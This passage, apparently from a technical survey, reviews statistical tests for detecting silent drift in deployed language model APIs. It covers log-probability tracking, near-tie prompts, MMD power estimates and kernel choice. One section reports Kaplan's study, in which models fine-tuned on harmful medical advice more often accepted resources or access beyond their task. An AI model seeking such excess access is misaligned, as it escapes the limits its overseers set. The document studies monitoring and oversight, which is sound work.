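A permutation test keeps its false alarm rate only if an unchanged model gives outputs from an unchanged distribution. This condition does not quite hold on real servers. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software and the other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the same model and software produced 80 different answers,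 even though the model always had to choose its most likely token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers of two open models, also requiring the most likely token each time, and no provider's answers ever exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy.

Such differences do not necessarily affect a test that compares distributions. But Cai and colleagues note that the MMD between two servers of the same model can be large, even when one belongs to a reputable provider, Together, and they conclude that one cannot fully trust the test. Gao's audit, the source they cite, reports a better result for Together than this suggests, since all four of Together's endpoints passed.

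Karvonen and colleagues measured harmless variation more directly. They ran three open models on different types of graphics processor and with different serving software, and compared the effects with those of deliberate faults. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching from one serving program (vLLM) to another (Hugging Face Transformers) changed the outputs about as much as storing part of the model's working memory at 8-bit precision. The researchers consider this change too large to count as noise, but leave the decision to the user. Leshin and colleagues tested their monitor on a similar switch between these two programs, and counted the resulting alarm as a correct detection.

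In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues used their monitor to track Kimi K2 at several providers. Nearly every new sample from DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, which made the model, triggered none. Leshin and colleagues concede that for some endpoints it is hard to tell a change from a permanent slight instability.

Collecting more outputs makes this problem worse. Suppose one server refuses a prompt 10% of the time and another 11%, and the reference sample comes from one server and the live sample from the other. A test at level 0.05 reports drift about 7% of the time with 250 outputs per side, only slightly above the intended 5%, but about 90% of the time with 20,000 per side.

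### Tests on text embeddings

There is less evidence on embeddings, and some of it is discouraging. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers built on four text encoders to tell a quantized model's outputs from the original's, using 10,000 training outputs from each version. For 8-bit versions of four models, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. An earlier study with the same set-up had reached about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart.

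A test on many answers could still detect quantization when a classifier's accuracy on single answers is near 50%. With about 2,000 validation outputs, the accuracy has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the true figure could be 51.5%. The classifier would then label an answer "quantized" three percentage points more often for the quantized model, and a test that compared these rates would need about 8,800 outputs per side to miss the change only 1% of the time. The Hamming test of Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models with 250. This comparison is rough because the experiments differed in their prompts and temperature. The Hamming test also had the advantage over the classifiers of comparing answers to the same prompt token by token, and quantization seems to change the choice of tokens more than the meaning or style that an encoder captures.

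*ASK-NN*, the nearest-neighbour test of July 2026, is a direct alternative to the MMD for comparing vectors. It pools the two samples and counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour. In simulations with 250 normally distributed vectors per sample and between 2 and 2,500 coordinates, the MMD with a Gaussian kernel was better at detecting a shift in the mean. The nearest-neighbour test was slightly better when the live vectors had a larger variance. An older version that counts neighbours in both samples lost almost all its power in the larger-variance case.

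In high dimensions, when the live points are more spread out than the reference points, almost every point's nearest neighbour is a reference point. Reference points therefore have a neighbour from their own sample more often than chance predicts, and live points less often, so the two effects cancel in a count over both samples. The same geometry suggests that the test could miss a model whose answers became less varied, a case the experiment did not test. The count over reference points would fall, and the test raises an alarm only when the count is high.

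*ASK-NN* also compares the tests on real embeddings of scientific abstracts written by people or GPT-4. Most methods, including the MMD, rarely missed the difference once the samples reached a moderate size. But a change from human to machine author is much larger than most updates to a deployed model, so we can infer little from this result about the sample size needed to detect drift.

Leshin and colleagues come closest to a working drift monitor based on embeddings. Their system sends 800 requests for each "fingerprint", keeps only the first token of every answer, and looks up a fixed vector for that token. It computes the energy distance between the old and new vectors for each prompt, sums these distances, and shuffles the old and new labels within prompts to get a p-value. A sequential test then combines the p-values of successive fingerprints.

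They tried five kinds of change on models they hosted themselves. The monitor caught four of them at the next fingerprint: a switch from Qwen to Llama, an upgrade within the Qwen family, a change of serving software and a move from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. Detecting the fifth, a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. There were no false alarms. Because these are single trials, they do not give the probability of a miss at any sample size. All 18 comparisons also used the same baseline fingerprint, so they were not independent evidence.

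### Reading the probabilities

A sampled token carries little information about the probabilities behind it. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, a monitor that records only the sampled token needs about 79,000 outputs from each version of the model to keep its chance of missing the change to 1%. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The same update raises the token's log probability by about 0.02. If the reported value varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 32 outputs from each version are enough.

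*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, from December 2025, builds a monitor on this idea. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and averages the log probability of each likely token over repeated requests. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new averages, with a threshold set by permutation. The paper compares this test with the Hamming MMD test and with a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, on 290 altered versions of five open models. The alterations ranged from a single step of fine-tuning to the removal of all the weights. For each prompt, every test used ten outputs from the original model and ten from the altered one.

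The paper reports the AUC, which is the probability that a comparison involving a changed model gives a larger test statistic than a comparison of an unchanged model with itself. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Hamming MMD | 0.670 | $146 |

If the test statistics were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.670 would correspond to a power of about 15% at a significance level of 0.05, and 0.915 to about 62%. The MMD's AUC is low partly because many of the alterations were tiny. When weights were deleted, the MMD reached an AUC of 0.9 only once half of them were gone, whereas the log-probability test reached it with one in 1,024 gone. The costs assume one request per prompt every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. At that rate, collecting the MMD test's ten outputs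 per prompt takes ten hours, and collecting a full new sample every hour would cost about ten times as much.

The same team sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of which could be confirmed. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply. The team had set a very strict threshold, 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, so most of the alarms are unlikely to be due to chance. The method's drawback is that it needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned them.

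An auditor who holds a copy of the weights can use other tests. Karvonen and colleagues describe a rank-based uniformity test, which draws one answer per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from the auditor's copy. It ranks the endpoint's answer among the others by the probabilities the copy assigns. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely. Their own method has both sides use the same random numbers, so that more than 98% of tokens agree when nothing is wrong. It detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, and an 8-bit working memory typically within 1,000 to 5,000. Both methods suit an auditor checking whether a provider serves the open model it advertises. Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish that problem from drift under a single model name, where often nobody outside the company has the weights.

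### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

Someone who sees only a model's text can still get more information from each output by choosing the right prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts whose two most likely first output tokens have nearly equal probabilities, and send them at the lowest possible temperature.

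A model gives each token a score, called a logit, and at temperature T it picks tokens with probabilities proportional to exp(logit/T). If only two tokens matter and their logits differ by g, the leading one has probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

A small change δ in the gap moves p by about p(1 − p)δ/T. The share of n outputs that show this token varies by chance with variance p(1 − p)/n. Squaring the movement and dividing by the variance gives

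n δ² p(1 − p) / T².

At a tie, p is 1/2 and the expression becomes nδ²/(4T²), which grows without limit as the temperature falls. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like exp(−g/T), faster than 1/T² grows, so the information in each output falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the same two cases hold for any number of tokens and almost every direction of weight change.

The table applies the rule n = ln(1/β)/(2D*) with β = 0.01 to an update that widens the gap by 0.02.

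| Gap before the update | Temperature | Outputs per side by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 184,000 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 254,000 |

In the limit of zero temperature, two tied tokens each appear half the time. If an update breaks the tie, the live sample contains only one of them. A test that raises an alarm whenever a token appears in one sample but not the other misses this change only if all n reference outputs are the surviving token, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. D* for this change is ½ ln 2, so the exponential formula exp(−2nD*) also gives 2⁻ⁿ. With seven outputs per side, the test misses 0.8% of such changes, and its false alarm rate is at most 3.1%. Here the exponent does predict the sample size, because there are only two possible outputs and the change is drastic. Chauvin and colleagues also show that, for any test, the two error probabilities sum to at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾.

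Real numbers should almost never tie exactly, but rounding and small server fluctuations make ties common in practice. The researchers tried 20,000 very short prompts on each of nine open models and found between 105 and 1,182 per model that gave more than one answer in three attempts at zero temperature. Their monitor uses five such prompts, with 50 reference outputs and three live outputs for each. With only three live outputs, the simple alarm rule would give a false alarm a quarter of the time for each prompt, so in the experiments they measured how far the token frequencies had moved and averaged this over the five prompts.

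On a similar set of small alterations, the monitor reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The Hamming MMD test, run at zero temperature to give it the same advantage, scored 0.61 at about that price and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. The claim that the method costs about 30 times less than existing methods that use only text is based on this comparison. Even after a single step of fine-tuning, the monitor's AUC was 0.87.

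At 73% of the 131 commercial endpoints tested, 1,000 candidate prompts were enough to find at least one near-tie. In a separate trial, monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one provider, Together, confirms that one of these changes occurred when it began redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

Leshin and colleagues object that someone has to find new prompts for every endpoint, and perhaps again after every change. The data support this objection, since a prompt that produced a near-tie in one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to produce one in a different model. The method also checks only the first token of an answer, so it would probably miss an update that changed only later tokens.

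### Drift of a known size

Most of these experiments measure change in the model's weights or settings. Kaplan instead measured change in behaviour that people care about, using drift he induced himself. His method, published in October 2026, compares the share of aligned answers before and after the drift and does not use a kernel test. The model answers 30 questions in six wordings each, and another language model judges whether each answer is aligned.

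One set of questions tests whether a model declines chances to gain more resources or access than its task needs. Kaplan put these questions to the reasoning model he had fine-tuned on partly harmful medical advice. With reasoning switched off, the share of aligned answers fell by 4.7 percentage points when 25% of the advice was harmful, by 15 at 50%, by 30 at 75% and by 43 at 100%.

He also reports that, with reasoning off, the design can detect a drift as small as about 8 points with 80% power, so the drop of 4.7 points was too small to detect reliably. With reasoning on, it can detect a drift of about 3 points, because the model then gives the aligned answer roughly 95% of the time and its answers vary less. The sample size needed therefore depends on how the model behaved before the change as well as on the size of the change. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as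 many questions. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and little from the judge, so a better judge would not have helped much.

To check for false alarms, Kaplan compared two samples from each of 40 model versions. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for two of the versions, as expected by chance. But the same unmodified model gave results up to about 3 points apart on different server instances, a difference as large as the smallest drift the instrument can detect.

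In Kaplan's preliminary study, two of the seven traits shifted clearly, but the overall score did not change. A kernel test that averages over many prompts dilutes a change in only a few of them in the same way.

### Has anyone measured the exponential rate?

None of these studies plots missed detections finely enough to show whether their rate falls exponentially with sample size. Gao and colleagues ran 100 simulations per setting, so they could not measure a missed-detection rate β much below 0.01. Their curves also average over models and prompt sets. Each combination has its own exponent, and an average of exponentials with different rates is not an exponential.

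The figures they give for 8-bit weights on characters allow a crude check of whether β falls exponentially with sample size. Between 10 and 50 outputs per prompt, β fell from 0.70 to 0.04, so −ln β rose from 0.36 to 3.2. That is a ninefold rise, whereas a pure exponential would give a fivefold rise. A steeper rise is expected at small sample sizes, where the terms that the exponent leaves out still matter, but two points are too few to show where the curve settles.

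*ASK-NN* plots the miss rate against sample size on real embeddings, but only for distinguishing human from machine writing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* ran 1,000 tests per altered model, enough to measure miss rates as low as a few in a thousand, but it reports the AUC instead of the miss rate. Chauvin and colleagues prove an exponential bound, but they also report the AUC in their experiments.

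Measuring the rate would take many more simulated tests. Estimating a β of 0.0001 to within about 10% requires a million. Generating fresh outputs for each test would be too expensive, so the tests would have to draw repeatedly from a stored collection. With long answers, this creates the artificial repeats that may have distorted the 16-bit comparison. A researcher could avoid this problem by using first tokens, which have few likely values, estimating their probabilities from stored outputs and simulating as many tests as needed.

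## How should a monitoring sample size be chosen?

Simulated tests can also give the sample size directly. Someone who has outputs from the old model and from a changed version can run the monitoring test on them hundreds of times at several sample sizes, then pick the smallest size at which the test detects the change often enough. This accounts for the kernel, the threshold and the length of the embeddings, which the rule based on the exponent leaves out. However, it requires outputs from a changed model, which are hard to get before the change has happened.

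### A stand-in for the change

The planner first has to decide the smallest change worth catching. It is better to state this as a change in behaviour, such as refusals rising by five percentage points or a tenth of requests going to a cheaper copy of the model, than as a value of the MMD. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of a model on programming tasks, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps, partly because two versions can fail the same task in different ways.

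The next step is to produce that change or a similar one. With an open model, one can quantize or fine-tune the weights. Very light fine-tuning can be enough, since Gao and colleagues' test detected an altered Llama 3 8B more than half the time after only 42 training steps. With a closed endpoint, one can substitute an older dated version, a different model, or the same model with an extra instruction in the user prompt, which imitates an edit to the system prompt.

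Testing on a series of stand-ins for drift is more informative than testing on one. Testing Kaplan's models, which were trained on increasing shares of harmful advice, shows the share at which detection begins. Mixing old and changed outputs in different proportions gives a similar series without any training.

Any stand-in may be easier to detect than the real change. Even for a single alteration, 8-bit weights, the power of the Hamming test varied greatly between models. It is safer to try several stand-ins and choose a sample size large enough to detect the hardest one that would matter.

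### Estimating power from pilot outputs

A pilot is a small collection of outputs from the old model and from the stand-in. For a test with n outputs per side, let c/n be the alarm threshold for the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD, and V(n) the variance of that estimate when the model has changed. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, derive a normal approximation for large samples:

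power ≈ Φ( MMD²/√V(n) − c/(n√V(n)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In words: power depends on how many standard deviations the true squared MMD lies above the threshold.

To use the formula at other sample sizes, one needs to know how V(n) shrinks. It has two parts:

V(n) ≈ A/n + B/n².

The second part, B/n², is roughly the variance of the estimate when nothing has changed, so shuffling the labels of the pilot outputs gives B as well as c. Sutherland and colleagues also give a formula that estimates V from the similarity scores at the pilot's sample size, n. Subtracting B/n² from this estimate and multiplying the result by n gives A.

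Yan and Zhang found that this kind of approximation matched the power in their high-dimensional simulations. It is less reliable when a change affects very few outputs, because a sample may contain none of them or several, so the estimate is far from normally distributed.

### An illustrative calculation

All the pilot figures in this example are invented. Suppose a monitor uses 25 prompts and matches outputs by prompt. The pilot has 20 outputs per prompt from the old model and 20 from an 8-bit copy, or 500 per side. It gives these estimates:

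- The squared MMD is 0.0020.
- Shuffling within prompts gives a standard deviation of 0.0008, so B = 0.0008² × 500² = 0.16.
- The 5% threshold is 0.0014, so c = 0.0014 × 500 = 0.70.
- The standard deviation with the change is 0.00102, so A is about 0.0002.

At 825 outputs per side, the threshold falls to 0.00085 and the standard deviation to 0.00069. The squared MMD then lies 1.67 standard deviations above the threshold, which gives a power of 95%.

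If the monitor runs thirty tests and divides the level equally among them, each test has a level of about 0.0017. If shuffling the pilot data gives a threshold of 0.0026 at that level, then c = 1.30.

| Outputs per side | Per prompt | Power at level 0.05 | Power at level 0.0017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 72% | 28% |
| 825 | 33 | 95% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 98% | 88% |
| 1,175 | 47 | 99.6% | 95% |

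If only a fifth of requests went to the 8-bit copy, both the squared MMD and A would be 25 times smaller. Reaching 95% power at level 0.05 would then take 25 times as many outputs, about 20,600 per side.

The planner should then check the chosen size by simulation. A program repeatedly draws 825 outputs per version from a larger pool and runs the complete test, including its shuffles, on each draw. It should draw without replacement within each simulated test, so that no output is used twice. With 400 simulated tests, an estimated power of 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point. To measure the false alarm rate, the program should also run the test on two samples from the old version, preferably collected on different days and servers.

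When the budget fixes the sample size, one can calculate the smallest drift that the sample can detect. For his comparison of aligned answers, Kaplan defines this minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to 80% power in a two-sided 5% test. The minimum is 1.16 times as large for 90% power and 1.29 times as large for 95%. Detecting the same drift with 95% power instead of 80% therefore takes about 66% more questions. On his noisier models, detecting a drift of five points with 80% power would take between 50 and 140 questions, each asked in six wordings.

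### When the pilot is wrong

The pilot in the example gives an estimated squared MMD of 0.0020 with a standard deviation of 0.00102, so the true value could easily be 0.0010. In that case, 825 outputs per side would give a power of about 60%, and reaching 95% would take 1,650 per side. For a given kind of change, the required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the squared MMD, so a pilot that overestimates the squared MMD by a factor of two leads to a sample about half the size needed.

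One remedy is to plan for a squared MMD at the lower end of the plausible range. Planning for 0.00114, which is 0.84 standard deviations below the pilot's estimate, raises the sample to about 1,450 per side. A larger pilot also helps. With 1,800 outputs per side, the standard deviation of its estimate would be about a fifth of the squared MMD. A pilot of this size costs little when the old model and the stand-in both run on one's own hardware.

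Small pilots can also underestimate variability. *Sample size planning for pilot studies* (2021) sets the pilot size for ordinary measurements so that a serious underestimate is unlikely. With ten normally distributed observations, for example, the estimated variance has a one in five chance of being below 60% of the true variance. A main study designed for 80% power would then have power of 58% or less. With 100 observations, there is the same one in five chance that the main study's power is about 75% or less.

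Choosing the most promising result from a pilot adds a further bias. In Kaplan's preliminary study, one of the traits that shifted clearly fell by about 18 points. When he tested that trait again with new questions, it fell by 12. The first estimate came from few questions and had a wide interval, so the two results are compatible. But a sample sized to detect a drop of 18 would have had fewer than half the questions needed to detect a drop of 12.

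### Prompts and repeats

A sample of 1,000 outputs per side could consist of ten outputs for each of 100 prompts or 100 outputs for each of ten prompts. Gao and colleagues found that power rose as they increased the number of prompts from one to 100. But they kept ten outputs per prompt, so the total sample grew too, and the result doesn't show how to divide a fixed total between more prompts and more outputs per prompt.

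If a statistic averages the squared MMD over K prompts, its random variation when behaviour has not changed is proportional to √K/n, where n is the total number of samples per side. At a fixed n, using more prompts therefore adds noise, but it also makes it more likely that at least one prompt reveals a change that affects only some topics.

The next table compares two changes with the same average squared MMD over all the prompts that users might send. The first affects a random fifth of prompts, and the second affects every prompt a fifth as strongly. With 100 outputs per side, the squared MMD on a prompt affected by the first change would be five standard deviations above zero. The calculation uses 1,000 outputs per side, a significance level of 0.05 and a normal approximation that ignores the extra variance caused by a change.

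| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Power, a fifth of prompts change | Power, every prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 24% | 100% |
| 5 | 200 | 69% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 74% | 94% |
| 25 | 40 | 60% | 64% |
| 100 | 10 | 26% | 26% |

With this budget, five to ten prompts work well for both changes. For a weaker change, spreading the budget over more prompts would make sense only if the budget were larger. Power also depends on the choice of statistic. For the change that affects a fifth of prompts, testing each of ten prompts separately at level 0.005 and raising an alarm if any test rejects would increase power from 74% to about 90%.

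A planner can also improve on a random choice of prompts by using the pilot to find those on which the stand-ins differ most from the old model. The planner can then keep a few unrelated prompts in case the real change is of another kind.

### Reference and live outputs

With n reference outputs and m live outputs, the threshold and the variance in the power approximation depend on sample size mainly through 1/n + 1/m. For a fixed m, a reference sample ten times the size of the live one reduces this sum by 45% compared with equal samples, and an unlimited one would reduce it by 50%.

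Suppose the same reference sample serves for T tests and every output costs the same. The total cost is then proportional to n + Tm, and for a given value of 1/n + 1/m it is lowest when

n = √T · m.

For thirty tests, the reference sample should be about 5.5 times the size of each live sample. In the example with a level of 0.0017, equal samples of 1,175 would need about 36,400 outputs in total. Using about 3,800 reference outputs and 695 live ones per test gives the same power with about 24,700 outputs in total.

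The planner has to collect a large reference sample before the model's behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues found only slight gains from a large reference sample, so it is worth simulating a design with unequal sample sizes before collecting the data.

### Training a kernel on part of the data

A better kernel can lower the required sample size without any change in the budget. Sutherland and colleagues choose the kernel that maximises an estimate of

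MMD²/√V,

the term that dominates the power formula in large samples. Maximising the MMD alone gave them a less powerful test, because it ignores the variance. The method can choose a single bandwidth or give each coordinate its own. It can also train a function that extracts features before an ordinary kernel compares them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train a neural network to learn the test's kernel. A Gaussian kernel applies the same bandwidth everywhere, whereas a deep kernel can be more sensitive to small differences in some regions of the data than in others. Liu and colleagues report higher power than earlier tests on benchmark and real data.

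An ordinary permutation test can't reuse the outputs that trained the kernel. A kernel trained to separate two samples will partly separate them even when they come from the same model, and shuffling their labels afterwards doesn't correct for this. The usual solution is to train the kernel on part of the data, often half, and run the test on the rest.

Splitting the sample is more likely to reduce the number of outputs needed when training can easily find the change. In the earlier example with a shift in one of 768 coordinates, the MMD test needed about 1,400 outputs per side. Someone could instead use about 300 outputs per side to find the coordinate that differs most, then test that coordinate on about 140 new ones. This would take around 450 outputs per side in total, about a third of what the MMD test needed.

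However, if the shift could point in any direction, the monitor has much more to learn in training. If it estimates the direction from half the data and tests for a shift along it on the other half, it needs about 2,000 outputs per side, counting both halves. An ordinary MMD test on all the data needs 1,400.

A drift monitor can often train its kernel on pilot outputs from the old model and the stand-ins for a changed model, which leaves all later reference and live outputs for testing. Because the kernel is fixed before testing, the false alarm rate stays at its set level. The kernel may be poor at detecting changes unlike the stand-ins, which is a reason to run a general-purpose kernel alongside it.

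*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) reports a gain of up to 33 percentage points over the strongest competing test on an equal total sample budget. The total budget is the right basis for comparing trained and untrained methods, since leaving out the training data can make a trained test seem to need fewer samples than it does. The paper's test scores each observation and compares the average scores, so after an alarm one can see which observations contributed most.

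### Using several kernels without splitting

A test can use several kernels instead of one. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes one such method, MMDAgg, which runs a test with each kernel on all the data and raises an alarm if any test statistic exceeds its threshold. These thresholds have to be stricter than the threshold for a single test, as with repeated tests.

Using several kernels usually requires only a modest increase in sample size. If ten kernels share a level of 0.05 equally, each test runs at 0.005. In the 768-coordinate example, the required sample would rise from 1,400 to about 1,720 outputs per side, even if nine of the kernels contributed nothing. Thresholds that account for the similarity between the kernels' results can make the increase smaller. A single test could therefore combine a trained kernel with a few standard bandwidths.

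Another way to avoid splitting the data is to use the same data to choose the kernel and run the test, with the threshold corrected for that choice. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* explains that an existing method of this kind works only with the linear-time estimate of the MMD, which can need so many more outputs that it cancels the benefit of not splitting.

*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) presents SPARKER, a method that trains on the same data it tests. SPARKER places a few Gaussian kernels where the inspected sample seems to differ from a reference sample and uses them to estimate the log ratio of the two densities. To calibrate the test, it retrains from scratch on many samples drawn from the reference data, which shows how large a difference the method estimates when there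 is none. It combines the results from several bandwidths into one p-value.

The design suits changes that affect a small share of outputs, because a kernel centred on the new behaviour comes closer to counting it than an ordinary MMD test does. Grosso and colleagues report detecting rare anomalies in spaces of thousands of dimensions with a few kernels. They use few because a more flexible model also picks up larger chance differences, which raises the threshold. The method needs fewer live outputs but more computation and a good supply of reference data.

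*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at ICML 2026, applies an adaptive test to batches of prompts. It compares the model's internal activations on a new batch with those on a reference set of ordinary prompts, so it needs no examples of the change in advance. The test returns a calibrated score and the features that account for it, and it detected unusual prompts mixed into a batch significantly better than standard two-sample tests. A closed endpoint doesn't expose the model's activations, but the same design could work on text embeddings of its outputs.

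### Normalising and truncating the MMD

The squared MMD sums differences along many directions in the kernel's feature space. As with correlated embeddings, a change along a direction in which ordinary outputs vary little can be hard to detect.

Lacroix, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD*, divide each squared difference by the variance along its direction and keep only the first T directions:

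D² = [nm/(n + m)] Σ_{t≤T} (difference along direction t)² / (variance along direction t).

For example, suppose the variances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and an update shifts the average along the tenth direction by some number of that direction's standard deviations. When the threshold mostly determines the sample size, the ordinary MMD test needs roughly 190 times as many outputs as a test that normalises the first ten directions. If the update shifts the average along the first direction instead, the normalised test needs about 2.7 times as many as the ordinary one. Normalising can therefore greatly reduce the sample needed to detect changes in features that the old model kept nearly constant, but it requires a moderately larger sample when the change is in the most variable feature.

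The directions and variances must be estimated from the samples, which is hard when the variances are small. In large samples, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with T degrees of freedom, but Lacroix and colleagues find this approximation inaccurate at 50 outputs per side. They derive a threshold for finite samples that requires neither permutation nor splitting. For a kernel with scores up to 1 and a level of 0.05, their proof needs at least about 3,900 outputs per side, and one of its conditions is even stricter. The evidence at smaller sizes comes from their simulations, where an estimated version of the threshold controlled false alarms and gave competitive power. A monitor could also calibrate the statistic by shuffling the labels, provided it recomputes everything that depends on them.

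In *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis*, Cui, Li and Song (2025) truncate the sum without dividing by the variances. They argue that the leading directions are well estimated and the rest mostly add noise. They find that their test has higher power than existing MMD tests, especially in high dimensions and with samples of unequal size, and that its threshold takes much less computation than one obtained by permutation.

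Truncation helps only if the change lies in the directions that remain. In the earlier example with 50 high-variance directions out of 768, an ordinary test needed about 480 outputs per side to detect a shift along one of the 50 and 8,700 for a shift along one of the others. Keeping only the 50 barely reduces the 480, because those directions already account for nearly all the noise, and it makes a shift along any of the others undetectable. A test that normalised all 768 directions would need about 1,400 outputs per side for either shift, if the variances were known exactly.

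Santoro and Panaretos (2025), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, also compare how the features vary and occur together. They represent each sample by a normal distribution with the sample's mean and covariance in feature space, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. With unlimited data and a suitable kernel, this divergence is zero if P = Q and infinite otherwise. In practice they add a regularising term to keep it finite and set the threshold by permutation. They report substantial gains in power for weak signals and high-dimensional data. An infinite divergence doesn't by itself mean that drift will be detected quickly, as the checkerboard example showed for an infinite D*.

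These gains come from simulated data, images and other standard benchmarks. A planner can check whether they hold for the deployed model by running each test on the same pilot outputs and comparing the required sample sizes.

### The hardest change of a given size

Minimax theory asks how many observations the best possible test needs for the hardest change of a given size. The answer depends on how one measures size and on which changes one allows. For densities in d dimensions with smoothness s, *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) gives the smallest reliably detectable distance as a constant times

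n^(−2s/(4s + d)),

where the distance Δ is the square root of the squared difference between the densities, added up over the whole space. Solving for n gives a sample size proportional to

Δ^(−2 − d/(2s)).

For ten dimensions and smoothness s = 1, halving the distance Δ multiplies the required sample by 128. When Δ² is 0.1, the expression is about 3,200 for ten dimensions and 10¹⁹³ for 768. These numbers are not sample sizes, because the theory does not specify the constant that multiplies the expression. But they show that no kernel can make a test good at detecting every smooth change in a long embedding.

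A permutation test with a Gaussian kernel can reach this rate if its bandwidth is suitable. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) reaches it with a bandwidth proportional to n^(−2/(d + 4s)), which shrinks because larger samples make finer differences detectable. In practice nobody knows the smoothness s for a language model's outputs. According to *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, MMDAgg adapts to an unknown smoothness by combining bandwidths, and it falls short of the rate by only a very slowly growing factor.

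Santoro and Panaretos describe the MMD test as suboptimal, which seems to contradict these results. They measure the size of a change by the Hellinger distance, which depends only on Σ√(P(y)Q(y)). The same sum determines D* when the two samples are of equal size, so two changes with the same D* are equally large by this measure. But one can be much harder to detect with an ordinary MMD test, because the kernel gives little weight to the directions in which that change lies. With suitable regularisation, tests that also use the covariance of the features can reach the best rate for certain classes of changes.

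A minimax rate can therefore help in choosing a method, but it is a poor guide to sample size. *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (2020) proves that no test can improve on the power of its modified MMD test by more than a constant factor, but a constant factor of three would still triple the required sample. The rate also depends on the smooth change that is hardest to detect, which may be a rapid, small oscillation in the density that no user would notice. A planner who simulates the test on plausible stand-ins for the drifted model gets a sample size for the changes that matter, with the constant included.
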